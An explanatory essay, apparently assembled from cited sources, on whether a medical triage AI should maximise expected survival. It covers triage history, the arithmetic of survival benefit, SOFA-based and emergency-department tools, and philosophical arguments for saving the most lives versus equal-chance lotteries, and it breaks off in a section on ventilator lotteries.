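# Whether a medical triage AI should maximise expected survival, and whether deaths may be accepted to uphold a principle

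## Triage and the rule of maximising expected survival

Triage means deciding which patients receive treatment first, or at all, when there are too few staff, machines or beds to treat everyone in time. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Emergency department nurses do it every day, and medics do it on battlefields. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors in some countries had to decide which patients would get ventilators, which support people who cannot breathe adequately on their own.

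Software now does part of this sorting. A triage AI is any program that scores, ranks or selects patients for a scarce resource, whether it advises a clinician or decides by itself. Its developers have to choose what the ranking should achieve. An obvious aim is for as many patients as possible to survive, but a program with that aim will always pass over the patients with worse odds. Some people would rather accept additional deaths than have a hospital treat the sick that way. They may want every patient to have an equal chance, or think it wrong to rank human beings against each other at all. The dispute is older than the software, and much of it depends on arithmetic.

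### From the battlefield to intensive care

Modern triage goes back to a French army surgeon, Dominique-Jean Larrey. When he joined the Army of the Rhine in 1792, armies left their wounded where they fell until the battle ended, and a soldier could wait 24 to 36 hours for a surgeon. Larrey built light sprung wagons, his "flying ambulances", which at their best cut the wait to about an hour, as Turner and Shah recount in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (2024). In his field hospitals the surgeons began "with the most dangerously wounded without regard to rank or distinction", and men with lesser wounds waited. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) points out that armies had always sorted their wounded, and that Larrey's innovation was to ignore rank when doing so.

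Treating the worst injured first works well only when surgeons can get to nearly everyone. Otherwise, a surgeon can spend an hour on a man who will die regardless, when that hour might have saved two others. In the First World War, French and Belgian doctors divided casualties into those likely to live regardless of care, those likely to die regardless of care, and those for whom immediate care could change the outcome. By the Korean War, medics used the label "expectant" for casualties they did not expect to save.

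Civilian hospitals inherited both practices. In an emergency department, a nurse ranks patients by urgency. Many American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that hospitals began to adopt in the late 1990s. A patient at level 5 may wait for hours, and mistakes in the ranking can kill people, but the department intends to treat everyone eventually.

In crisis triage, some patients who need a life-saving resource will not get it. *Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses* gives the usual slogans, "doing the best for everyone" for daily triage and "doing the best for the most" for disaster triage. According to *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation*, treating the "worst first" yields poor results once resources run short, and priority should then go to less critical patients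 with a better chance of surviving. Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Individual Triage*, make the same distinction for intensive care. While there are enough ventilators, a hospital can admit patients in order of arrival and transfer the overflow elsewhere. When there are not enough, admitting patients in that order means that some people with good chances of survival die because they fell ill late.

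Governments and medical bodies have written rules for this situation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews the guidelines that 26 American states had for allocating scarce resources, including New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines. At the time, no hospital had put such guidelines into practice. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* examines a French protocol that gives intensive care to the patients most likely to benefit, in order to save the most lives. The dispute over maximising survival is about rules like these, not about treating a heart attack before a sprained ankle, which very few people object to.

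### The survival-maximising rule

Suppose *n* patients need a ventilator and a hospital has only *k*. Write *p* for a patient's chance of surviving with a ventilator and *q* for the same patient's chance without one. The difference, *b* = *p* − *q*, is that patient's survival benefit. If the hospital ventilates a group of patients *S*, the expected number of survivors is

(sum of *p* over the patients in *S*) + (sum of *q* over everyone else)

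which is the same as

(sum of *q* over all *n* patients) + (sum of *b* over the patients in *S*).

The hospital's choice affects only the second of these last two sums, so the expected number of survivors is largest when the hospital ranks patients by survival benefit and ventilates the top *k*. The survival-maximising rule is therefore to choose the set *S*, of at most *k* patients, with the largest total survival benefit.

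Survival benefit is easy to confuse with prognosis, the patient's outlook with treatment. The table shows three invented patients who need one ventilator.

| Patient | Chance with ventilator | Chance without | Survival benefit | Expected survivors among the three if this patient gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 1.00 |
| B | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 1.35 |
| C | 15% | 0% | 15 points | 1.05 |

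A hospital that favoured the best prognosis would choose A, who would probably have lived anyway. One that favoured the sickest would choose C. The survival-maximising rule favours B, whose chance of survival the machine raises most. This point is often left out of discussions of ventilators because the usual assumption is that nobody survives without one. In that case *q* is zero for every patient, so benefit equals prognosis and the two rankings agree. The rankings can differ for an intensive care bed, because some patients would survive on an ordinary ward.

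Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, describe a simple case in which two men need the same ventilator. Jason, who is 52, has a 90% chance of recovery. Alessandro, who is 68 and has a chronic lung disease, has a 10% chance. On average, treating ten patients like Jason would save nine of them, while treating ten like Alessandro would save one.

How long each patient needs a ventilator also matters, because no one else can use it until that patient recovers or dies. In an example from Savulescu and colleagues, Alessandro needs the ventilator for four weeks and four other people need it for one week each, so the choice is between saving one person and saving four. Pugh and colleagues present a formula, which some of them had helped to develop earlier, that divides a patient's chance of survival by the ratio of their expected time on the ventilator to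 the average time. A patient with a 60% chance who needs ten days, where the average is five, scores 60% ÷ 2 = 30%. A patient with a 40% chance who needs the usual five days scores 40% and gets priority. This ranking produces more expected survivors, since ten ventilator-days yield 0.6 if the first patient uses them and 0.8 if two patients of the second kind use them one after the other.

The formula uses the chance of survival with treatment but leaves out the chance without it, so it ranks patients correctly only where the untreated have no real chance of surviving. It also assumes a queue for the machine, because freeing it early has no benefit if nobody else will need it next week.

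Patients also get better or worse while they are on the ventilator, so the question can come up again every day. Grand-Clément and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices made in sequence under uncertainty. A patient moves from one state of health to another, with probabilities that depend on what the doctors do, until the patient leaves hospital alive or dies. A model of every patient and the shared stock of ventilators together would be too large to solve, so the researchers model one patient at a time and attach penalties to each decision to represent the shortage that everyone else faces. They then restrict the solution to small decision trees, because staff have to apply the rule under stress and the public has to be able to debate it.

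If a rule allows triage decisions to be revisited, following it may mean taking a ventilator from one patient and giving it to another with a better prognosis. This is called reallocation, and it is more contentious than choosing between two patients who have just arrived. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, report that there is no international consensus on it and that it is unlawful in some European countries.

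The rule as stated counts survivors. Another rule counts life-years, the total number of years that patients can expect to live after treatment. A patient with a 60% chance of survival and five further years to live contributes 3 expected life-years, while one with a 40% chance and thirty further years contributes 12. The first patient therefore has priority if we count survivors, but the second does if we count life-years. Savulescu and colleagues treat the number of lives and their length as separate rules of thumb. They add that for a utilitarian, who judges an action by the total well-being it produces, length matters but the number of lives does not matter in itself. So a defender of saving the most lives need not be a utilitarian, and a consistent utilitarian will sometimes depart from the rule. In the simulations that *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* reports,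 however, ventilator protocols that saved more lives on average also saved more life-years.

### Scores and software

A hospital can only estimate these chances, and many triage protocols do so with the SOFA score, short for Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. European intensive care specialists devised it at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published the final version in 1996, as Yu, Sun and colleagues relate in *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* (2026). It covers six organ systems and gives each of them 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function:

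- lungs, from the oxygen level in the blood relative to the oxygen the patient is breathing in;
- blood clotting, from the platelet count;
- liver, from bilirubin;
- circulation, from blood pressure and the drugs needed to support it;
- brain, from the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test of consciousness;
- kidneys, from creatinine and urine output.

The SOFA total runs from 0 to 24, and doctors can recalculate it every day. Higher totals are associated with higher mortality, which explains the score's appeal for triage. But as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (2025), its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict who would die. An updated version, SOFA-2, was published in 2025. In the 3.34 million patient encounters behind *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, it was only slightly better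 than the original at distinguishing patients who died in intensive care from those who survived. The score also poses a problem for the survival-maximising rule because it measures how ill a patient is now, without separately estimating the same patient's chances of survival with and without a ventilator. It is therefore closer to a prognosis than to a measure of survival benefit.

The simplest triage AI is a score of this sort that a computer calculates from the patient's electronic record, a task SOFA-2 makes easier. Tools that help a nurse order a queue are more elaborate. Three emergency departments in one American health system introduced one such tool, TriageGO, between 2021 and 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of the tool's maker, describes how it works. When a patient arrives, the program takes in their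 age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means of arrival. It estimates three risks: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It then applies thresholds to those risks to recommend a level from 1 to 5, with a short explanation in ordinary language, and the nurse may follow or overrule the recommendation.

Another tool, KATE, helps nurses assign levels on the Emergency Severity Index. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization* mentions KATE and describes another system in clinical use, which recommends how to route patients through the department. A program could also allocate beds or ventilators, as the decision trees of Grand-Clément and colleagues would if a hospital adopted them. Anyone can also consult a language model, and Basu counts the chatbots that people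 use at two in the morning among the software that now makes a first estimate of urgency.

TriageGO and KATE rank patients in a queue, and a hospital could not switch such a tool to crisis triage unchanged. A program that puts the patients at highest risk of death first will give the ventilator to the sickest, like patient C in the table, even if it would help them little. To maximise expected survival, the program would have to predict how much the ventilator would improve each patient's chance of survival, and rank patients by that instead.

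### One hundred pairs of patients

In a hypothetical case, there are 100 pairs of patients and one ventilator for each pair. In every pair, one patient has a 60% chance of surviving with the ventilator and the other has a 40% chance. Neither can survive without it. All the patients would need the ventilator for the same length of time and could expect to live the same number of years afterwards, and none can be transferred elsewhere. Keßler and Krumpal asked survey participants to make a similar choice between two patients who needed the same ventilator, though the patients in the survey also differed in several other ways.

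The survival-maximising rule gives all 100 ventilators to the patients with the 60% chance. On average, 60 of them survive, and no other allocation saves more. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is about 5, so the actual number will usually lie between 50 and 70. The other 140 are expected to die, 40 on a ventilator and 100 without one.

None of the 100 patients with the 40% chance is ever treated, so all of them die, although about 40 would have lived if they had been given the ventilators. The rule excludes the group with the lower chance however small the gap is. If the chances were 51% and 49%, following the rule would save only two more people on average than the reverse allocation, and the patients with the 49% chance would still never get a ventilator.

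Each time a ventilator goes to the patient with the lower prognosis, the expected number of survivors falls by 0.2, so five such choices lead to one additional expected death. For any rule other than maximising expected survival, the number of additional expected deaths is 60 minus the number of survivors expected under that rule. Giving every ventilator to the patient with the 40% chance would lead to 20 additional expected deaths, the most possible in this example if all the ventilators are used.

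### Ways of refusing the rule

A designer who refuses to maximise survival may want to maximise something else, such as life-years. Keßler and Krumpal list other criteria that people have advocated: priority for the sickest, for people who have served others in the past, for instance by getting vaccinated, and for those likely to do so in future, such as parents raising children. A program built on any of these still ranks patients and leaves some with no chance, though the criterion changes which patients those are.

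A constraint, by contrast, lets the program try to save as many people as it can but forbids certain actions, even when they would save more. It might forbid considering disability or reallocating a ventilator. Many such constraints rest on an idea of dignity, the equal standing of each person, which on some views forbids ranking people by the worth of their lives. Whether a ban on considering disability reduces expected survival depends on why patients' chances differ. If the patients with the 40% chance have a worse infection, the ban changes nothing and 60 people still survive. If their chances are worse because of a disability, and the program has no other sign of the difference, it can no longer tell which patient in each pair is more likely to survive.

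An equal-chance lottery drops the ranking and gives every eligible patient the same chance of the ventilator, while a weighted lottery softens the ranking by varying the chances, for example in proportion to survival benefit. First come, first served tends to disadvantage people who live far from a hospital, so it is not an equal lottery, though it can look like one in which arrival time is the draw. Pugh and colleagues also criticise it for this unfairness. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, thinks doctors find it more comfortable because it appears as if nobody has made a decision.

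Lastly, the program may decline to rank anyone. A doctor or committee will then choose who gets the ventilators, or they will go to whoever arrives first, and the number of survivors depends on which of these happens. To treat patients strictly equally, a hospital could give the ventilator to neither patient, an option that Keßler and Krumpal mention and that would leave all 200 people in the example dead. It could also share each machine between two patients. *A model-based evaluation of the efficacy of COVID-19 social distancing* simulates four ways of coping with full hospitals, including a policy of this kind that gives everyone the same imperfect care. Sharing would save more than 60 of the 200 only if the two patients' chances of survival on a shared ventilator added up to more than 60%.

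## The case for saving the most lives

Many defenders of the survival-maximising rule think that treating patients as equals requires it, and few describe it as giving up fairness for better results. Official guidance largely supports the rule. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* cites an international study in which virtually all triage guidelines appealed to maximising benefits, and quotes the British Medical Association's formula, "the greatest medical benefit to the greatest number of people".

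### Why more lives count for more

When philosophers debate whether to save the greater number, they tend to use a simpler case than a ventilator. A doctor has a drug that will save either one patient, who needs all of it, or five others, who each need a fifth. Most people think the doctor must save the five. Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?*, and Parfit (1978) replied to him in *Innumerate Ethics*.

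Parfit replies that the single person, whom he calls David, would lose as much by dying as any one of the five would, but the five together would lose more than David. Some people object that the losses of separate people do not add up, since nobody suffers the total. Parfit quotes C. S. Lewis's version of this objection, which is that when two people in a room have toothache, nobody feels a double toothache. Parfit answers that a person can sensibly judge fifty minor headaches in their own life to be worse than one migraine, though they would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people have one such headache each, the total suffering is about the same. And if a sum of pain is real only when a single person feels it, Parfit thinks we could just as well require that they feel it all at one moment, which would make a long illness no worse than its worst moment.

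Someone who adds up losses in this way need not accept every possible trade. Parfit allows for the view that we should spare one person a great harm rather than spare any number of people much smaller harms. But deaths are equal harms, and when harms are equal, he thinks we should save the greater number of people. He ends with the line "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Some philosophers who are not utilitarians also conclude that we should save the most lives, but for different reasons. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* (Palacios-González, Pugh and colleagues, 2021), which applies these arguments to ventilators, quotes one from Frances Kamm. If we would toss a coin to choose between saving one person and saving another, and would still toss it when the choice is between one person and five, the four extra people make no difference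 to what we do. Kamm thinks this denies that they matter as much as anyone else.

Doggett holds in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* that arguments of this kind fail. Munoz-Dardé (2005) thinks they are circular. In *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, she argues that the extra people did count, because their need was among those that obliged the rescuer to act, and that only someone who already thinks numbers matter will expect their arrival to change how the rescuer decides whom to save. Muñoz (2024) uses voting theory to explain the stalemate in *Each Counts for One*. Under both majority rule and a unanimity rule, which gives everyone a veto, the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences, so nobody's vote is worth more than anybody else's. A duty to save the larger group resembles majority rule, and permission to save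 either group resembles unanimity. Only under majority rule does one more voter always break a tie, and Muñoz argues that equality does not demand this.

If Muñoz is right, Parfit's closing line proves less than it seems to, and the case for saving the most lives depends on his claim about losses. That claim is hard to reject, because anyone who does seems bound to accept that a fire that kills fifty people is no worse than a fire that kills one.

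The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Munoz-Dardé quotes at length, took a position between the two sides. Suppose the doctor gives the whole drug to the one patient. None of the five can complain that the doctor owed it to them, Anscombe wrote, because it went to somebody who needed it and was not wasted. All six could complain only if the doctor gave it to nobody. Yet she also called the larger number "a perfectly intelligible reason" for choosing the five. Munoz-Dardé therefore distinguishes a reason that makes a choice understandable from one that makes it a duty. On this view, a hospital that follows the survival-maximising rule acts for a good reason and does not wrong the patients it passes over, but a hospital that chose differently for another good reason would not wrong anybody either.

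Munoz-Dardé admits that her view looks fanatical if the choice is between one person and a billion. She thinks public policies should often save the larger number when the difference is great, but her reason is that there are limits on what any one person can claim from shared resources.

### Choosing without knowing which patient one will be

Another argument uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Savulescu applies it to a coastguard who can reach only one of two lifeboats, one carrying five sailors and the other carrying one. Someone who did not know which of the six sailors they were would have a 5/6 chance of living if the coastguard always went to the larger group, and a 1/2 chance if the coastguard tossed a coin. A purely selfish person would therefore choose the rule that saves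 the most people, whether or not losses add up.

The same calculation works for pairs of patients who need one ventilator and will die without it.

| Choice | Rule | Chance of living, larger group or better prognosis | Chance of living, single sailor or worse prognosis | Chance for someone who does not know which they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sailors or one | Save the five | 100% | 0% | 83% |
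| | Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% or 20% prognosis | Treat the better prognosis | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| | Toss a coin | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 60% or 40% prognosis | Treat the better prognosis | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| | Toss a coin | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Maximising gives the higher average chance of survival in every case, but its advantage falls from 33 percentage points in the lifeboats to 5 in the last pair. When the difference is that small, a chooser might reasonably care about how the chances are spread as well as about the average. Someone who looked only at the worst position would prefer the coin, which gives the patient with the poorer prognosis a 20% chance of survival instead of none. But the worst outcome is death, and somebody dies untreated under either rule, so this cautious chooser has to value having had a chance even when the patient dies.

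The argument is strongest for people who do not know which patient they would be. A healthy person of 30 does not know what condition they will be in when the next pandemic arrives, and can think about a triage rule much like insurance. Somebody with severe lung disease already knows which column of the table they will probably be in. If they would always be the patient with the 40% chance, changing from a coin toss to the survival-maximising rule cuts their chance of living from 20% to zero. The same change raises the chance of living from 30% to 60% for somebody who is sure of being the other patient.

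Savulescu's version of the argument deliberately excludes this knowledge, because a just rule is supposed to be one that people would choose without knowing who gains from it. But then the argument no longer appeals to the self-interest of the patient with lung disease. That patient has to agree to be impartial first, and may think that equal chances are the impartial arrangement. Munoz-Dardé accepts that a policy of saving the greater number gives a person without this knowledge the best odds, but she doubts that this shows anybody is wronged when a rescuer saves the smaller number.

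Parfit offers a better answer to such a patient. He thinks David does nothing wrong in preferring his own rescue to that of the five, since people may give some priority to their own lives. A stranger deciding whom to save does not have that permission to favour David. Similarly, a patient with a poor prognosis can reasonably want the hospital to hold a lottery, and the hospital can still be right to refuse.

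Parfit also considers a case in which the five ask David to pay his share of a rescue service that will always save them first. He agrees that this would be unfair and proposes that the five pay David's share. People with chronic illnesses are in a similar position when their taxes or premiums buy ventilators that a crisis rule would deny them. A health system could compensate them in advance, for example with better care in ordinary times. That would address a complaint about paying for the machines, but it would be little comfort to someone refused one.

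### Chances, weeks and staff

Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson, a doctor and ethicist at Oxford, make the practical case with two comparisons. Among patients who will die without a ventilator, ventilating ten who have a 20% chance of survival saves two, while ventilating ten who have an 80% chance saves eight. One ventilator can treat three patients for two weeks each in the time it takes to treat one patient who needs it for six weeks.

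If patients differ in both their chance of survival and how long they need a ventilator, the two effects multiply. Over six weeks, a ventilator used by three patients in turn, each with an 80% chance of survival, saves 2.4 lives on average. If one patient with a 20% chance uses it for the whole six weeks, it saves 0.2, a twelfth as many. Savulescu and colleagues extend the reasoning to staff. In their example, oxygenating one patient's blood outside the body takes three staff, who could instead ventilate one patient each.

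*An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues, 2020) turns these figures into a procedure. Doctors estimate each patient's chance of survival, adjust it for the expected length of stay, and sort the patients into three bands. Those above about 80% get the ventilator. Those below about 10% usually get ward care or palliative care. The thresholds depend on how scarce ventilators are. The upper one might rise to 90% in a severe shortage, and the lower one might fall to 5% in a milder one. The paper lists several options for choosing within a band, including a lottery, priority for health workers or the young, and a fixed trial of treatment that doctors stop if the patient does not improve.

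They think every country should adopt the first step, in which patients with better chances go first, and that each society can decide the rest. All six published guidelines and proposals they compared gave weight to the chance of survival, but none considered how long a patient would need the machine, which is a strange omission if the purpose is to save the most lives.

### From one against five to 60% against 40%

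Parfit and Kamm discuss rescues that are certain to succeed, with more people on one side than on the other. Kamm's argument does not apply when two patients need one ventilator, because there is one person on each side and so no extra person for the hospital to ignore. Both also stand to lose the same thing, their life.

Once the hospital adopts a policy, the choice is again between saving more people and saving fewer. Over the 100 pairs described earlier, always treating the patient with the better prognosis rather than the worse means about 60 survivors instead of 40, which is like choosing a lifeboat with three people in it over a lifeboat with two. Unlike in the lifeboat case, nobody could ever name the additional survivors. Savulescu and colleagues do not think this matters, because for a utilitarian an unidentified life is worth as much as an identified one. Anyone who agrees can apply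 the lifeboat argument to the choice of policy, and then use the policy to decide between the two patients in front of the doctor.

The argument is weaker here, however. In a footnote, Parfit says there is always some reason to toss a coin, because it gives each person an equal chance. When two strangers have the same amount to lose, tossing a coin does not increase the expected loss. He believes the reason for tossing it is outweighed when the choice is between one stranger's life and another's arm, or between David and the five. The pair at 60% and 40% falls between these examples. Tossing a coin there would save one fewer life in every ten pairs on average, and Parfit does not say how large a loss must be to outweigh an equal chance. A reader could accept everything he says about David and still toss the coin for these two patients.

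Many members of the public seem to feel the same way. In a survey Savulescu describes, all but two respondents sent the coastguard to the five sailors, but coin tossing became much more popular when patients' chances of survival were as close as 49% and 51%. Even the three-band procedure does not always favour the patient with the better prognosis. With the thresholds Savulescu and colleagues suggest, and equal lengths of stay, patients at 60% and 40% would both fall in the middle band, where a lottery is one of the options they consider defensible. They accept it partly because it affects overall survival less once the patients with the best and worst prognoses are excluded.

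### Fairness and the habits of public health

A defender of the rule can also argue that maximising is a fair way to share out care, because health services already accept delays and refusals that lead to some deaths in order to save more lives. During the pandemic, hospitals cancelled routine operations while beds were short, and Savulescu and colleagues expected that some of the patients kept waiting would suffer for longer or die. An English court accepted similar reasoning in 1995, when Sir Thomas Bingham ruled against the father of Jaymee Bowen, a girl with leukaemia who had been refused a second bone marrow transplant because of its cost and low chance of success. Savulescu quotes Bingham's view that a limited budget should go to "the maximum advantage of the maximum number of patients".

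These precedents do answer the complaint that a fair policy never leaves anyone to die, since every policy on scarce care leaves some people to die. Munoz-Dardé imagines a disease that kills one teenager in a hundred million, and finding a cure would take all the money now spent on education, the arts and the humanities. The teenager's need could hardly be greater, but most people would hesitate to give up all that spending for a cure.

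But a cancelled operation is usually only delayed, and the risk falls on a large and varied group. In crisis triage, refusal is often final, and a strict survival-maximising rule always refuses the patients with the lower chance of survival. Bowen's case is closer to crisis triage because doctors expected treatment to fail, though the competing patients were an unnamed public rather than somebody in the next bed. These precedents show that accepting deaths to save more people can be fair, but they leave open whether it is fair to put all of those deaths on the same kind of patient.

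Palacios-González and colleagues are more cautious than this defence requires. They see a "radical tension" between saving the most lives and fairness, and argue that saving lives should take some precedence. They find the same tension when a government distributes new ventilators among hospitals. A ventilator may save more people in a hospital with more intensive care nurses per patient, but sending ventilators wherever mortality is already low could favour better-off communities.

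### Lives or life-years

Patients with the same chance of survival can have very different life expectancies. Savulescu compares a 20-year-old, who can expect roughly 60 more years, with a 60-year-old, who can expect roughly 20. If the ventilator would certainly save whichever patient received it, the two choices are equal under a rule that counts survivors. But someone who did not know which patient they would be could expect an average of 30 more years if the hospital saved the younger one, and only 10 if it saved the older. This argument therefore supports counting life-years, as utilitarianism does.

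Savulescu and colleagues deny that this is ageist in any objectionable sense, because age matters only as a guide to how long a patient will live. If the younger patient had fewer years left, the older one would get priority. A 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who could each expect 20 more years would have equal priority. Someone who wants to save the 35-year-old needs a different reason, such as the idea that a person who has lived fewer years deserves more.

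Parfit's slogan is less helpful here, because the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old count equally if each person counts for one, but the 20-year-old counts three times as much if each year does. Adding up losses favours counting years, since the younger patient loses more by dying, but it gives up the simplest reason for saying that the rule treats patients as equals. This may be why some guidelines give life-years a secondary role. One of the six in the comparison used them only to choose between patients with similar chances of survival. The three-band procedure leaves them to an optional second stage, where a hospital might require an expected five years of life after treatment.

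The main objection to counting life-years is that life expectancy partly depends on how society has treated people. *COVID-19 triage decisions should 'ignore life-years saved,' writes bioethicist in Medical Care* (Medical Xpress, 2020) summarises an editorial in which John Stone, a bioethicist at Creighton University, makes this case. Groups that have long been disadvantaged, including racial and ethnic minorities, have fewer expected years on average. A rule that counts years therefore also gives them lower priority for ventilators, which adds to the original injustice. Suppose two 55-year-olds each have a 60% chance of surviving. One grew up poor, has diabetes and can expect another 15 years if they survive, while the other can expect 30. A hospital that counts lives treats them as equals, but one that counts life-years values the first patient's treatment at 9 expected years and the second's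 at 18.

Parfit's essay partly supports Stone. Parfit writes that when we ask who is worst off, we must look at whole lives, and that people who have already suffered more have a stronger claim to be spared further suffering. On that view, past hardship is a reason to move the first patient up the list. But the same view favours the young over the old, since a person who dies at 20 has had much less life than one who dies at 60. Stone rejects that priority too. He would treat a younger and an older patient alike if they were equally likely to live for more than a few months after leaving hospital.

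The simulations in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* suggest that refusing to count life-years may not lose many of them. It is less clear that Stone can reject life-years and still give priority to patients who are more likely to survive their hospital stay, because the diabetes and lung disease that shorten a poor person's life also make that person more likely to die on a ventilator. Counting only survivors removes the disadvantage of a shorter life expectancy after discharge, but leaves the disadvantage of a lower chance of surviving the hospital stay.

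## The case for giving each patient an equal chance

If a hospital aims only to save as many patients as possible, a patient with badly damaged lungs comes last, whatever caused the damage. In an equal-chance lottery, that patient would be as likely to get a ventilator as anyone else who needs one. Bioethicist Diego Silva considers a lottery the only fair way to share out care in an acute shortage, according to the University of Sydney's *Lottery for ventilators* (2020). In 1977, Taurek published the best-known philosophical argument for leaving such choices to chance.

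### Worse for whom?

Taurek imagines that David owns a drug that could save five other people, but needs all of it to save himself. Taurek thinks David may keep it. The five have no right to it, and if they tell David that five deaths are worse than one, he can reply "Worse for whom?" Taurek thinks that if the drug instead belonged to someone who is fond of David, that person could also give it to him. But if impartial people had a duty to save the five, he argues, merely liking David could not cancel that duty, just as it could not cancel a contract to deliver the drug to the five. He concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have special obligations to the people involved.

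That leaves the question of how a stranger to all six should choose. Taurek cares about a death because of what the dying person loses, and none of the five loses any more because four others die too. If he could rescue either five objects or one from a fire, and all six were equally valuable, he would take the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. He refuses to value people in this way. Since he is equally concerned for all six people, he would toss a coin to give each a 50% chance. He would also toss a coin if the choice were between one person and fifty.

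Parfit replied that losses do add up. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, disputes the inference from David's choice to the stranger's. David may keep the drug because it is his and because he would die without it. Suppose instead that David is one of six sick people in the wilderness who find a first-aid kit that belongs to none of them. Lawlor thinks it would no longer be absurd to ask David to weigh five lives against his own. A stranger who saves the five gives up nothing, so David's permission to save himself does not extend to the stranger's choice. This seems right, but the coin toss keeps some appeal, and Lawlor believes that giving each person a chance has moral value.

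Hospital ventilators usually belong to the public or to an institution that serves it, and Taurek treats shared resources differently. He imagines a coastguard captain who can evacuate either many people from the north of a volcanic island or a few from the south. If the islanders bought the ship together, without knowing where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all have agreed to save the larger number, for the same reason as people behind a veil of ignorance. The captain would then have a duty to go north, and this duty would not depend on the claim that more deaths are worse than fewer. But if some people always live in the south, they know they will lose under this policy. Taurek thinks they might insist on equal chances, a lower contribution or compensation elsewhere if they had the bargaining power.

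People with severe lung disease are in the same position as those southerners. Taurek's essay therefore supports tossing coins in hospitals less than its reputation suggests. Under its argument, a health service could maximise survival if its members had agreed to this without knowing their own prospects. The essay supports a lottery mainly for patients who knew in advance that they would lose out under that policy.

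### Claims and surrogates

The philosopher John Broome bases the case for lotteries on a more general principle, that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims, as Sharadin explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016). A claim is something owed to a particular person, not just a reason why it would be good for them to have the thing. If two people have equal claims to £90, each should get £45. If one claim is twice as strong, the split should be £60 and £30. A hospital cannot divide a ventilator, but it can divide the chances of getting it, and Broome regards a lottery weighted by the strength of claims as a substitute for dividing the good itself.

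On this account, fairness concerns only how people's treatment compares. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that candidates who all receive the same amount have been treated with perfect fairness, even if they all receive nothing. It would therefore be perfectly fair to leave the ventilator off and let both patients die. The reason to use it is that somebody will live. Broome weighs fairness against the good that a choice would do, and when the choice is between saving one person and saving five, he thinks the additional lives already outweigh the fairness of a lottery. A coin toss would save three people on average, while choosing the larger group would save five.

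Whether two patients with different prognoses have equal claims depends on what creates a claim. If need creates it, a patient with a 60% chance of survival and one with a 40% chance have equal claims, since each will die without the ventilator. If the strength of a claim depends on how much treatment would help, the patient with the 60% chance has the stronger one. Need cannot be all that matters, because a patient whom the ventilator could not save has no claim to it, however ill they are. But this does not show that a patient with half the chance of survival has half the claim.

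### Tickets for groups and tickets for people

In the choice between David and the five, a coin toss gives everyone a 50% chance of being saved. A lottery weighted by group size gives David a 1/6 chance and the five a 5/6 chance. In Timmermann's *The individualist lottery* (2004), each of the six people gets one ticket, instead of tickets going to groups, and the rescuer saves the winner along with anyone else who can be saved at the same time. David's chance is again 1/6. Each of the five has a 5/6 chance, because all five are saved if any of them wins.

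Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, explains why weighted lotteries appeal to people who dislike both tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. Kamm's complaint that a coin toss makes additional people count for nothing also applies to a rescuer who always saves the larger group. If the choice is between one person and three, and a second person joins the smaller group, the rescuer still saves the three. In a weighted lottery, each person gets a ticket, so every additional person changes the odds.

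Timmermann considers his lottery equivalent in practice to the one weighted by group size, but Adams finds a case where they differ. A swimmer can save the people on only one of two rocks. He sees one person on the first and two on the second, draws lots at odds of 1/3 to 2/3, and the single person wins. He then notices a third person on the second rock and draws again, at 1/4 to 3/4, and the second rock wins. Finally, he notices one more person on each rock, which makes it two against four. If only proportions matter, the result of the first draw stands, because the proportions are the same, and he must turn back to the first rock. Adding one person to each side has reversed his duty, even though the two newcomers count equally. Under Timmermann's lottery he would draw again, because the newcomers were not in the earlier draws. A hospital would also need a rule for drawing again when patients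 arrive after a draw.

Other critics reject the compromise altogether. Lawlor points out that in a weighted lottery between saving one person and saving a million, the one person will occasionally win and the million will die. Huseby (2011), in *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?*, argues that people who do not judge actions by outcomes alone (non-consequentialists) have better reason to toss a coin than to use the individualist lottery.

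### A lottery for ventilators

When two patients need one ventilator, each holds one ticket in Timmermann's lottery, so the choice is a coin toss whatever their prognoses. The lottery favours some patients over others only if they need the ventilator for different lengths of time. Wang (2021), in *The fairness of ventilator allocation during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, describes one patient who needs it for two weeks and two others who need it for one week each. With one ticket each, the first patient has a 1/3 chance of treatment, and the other two have a 2/3 chance of being treated one after the other.

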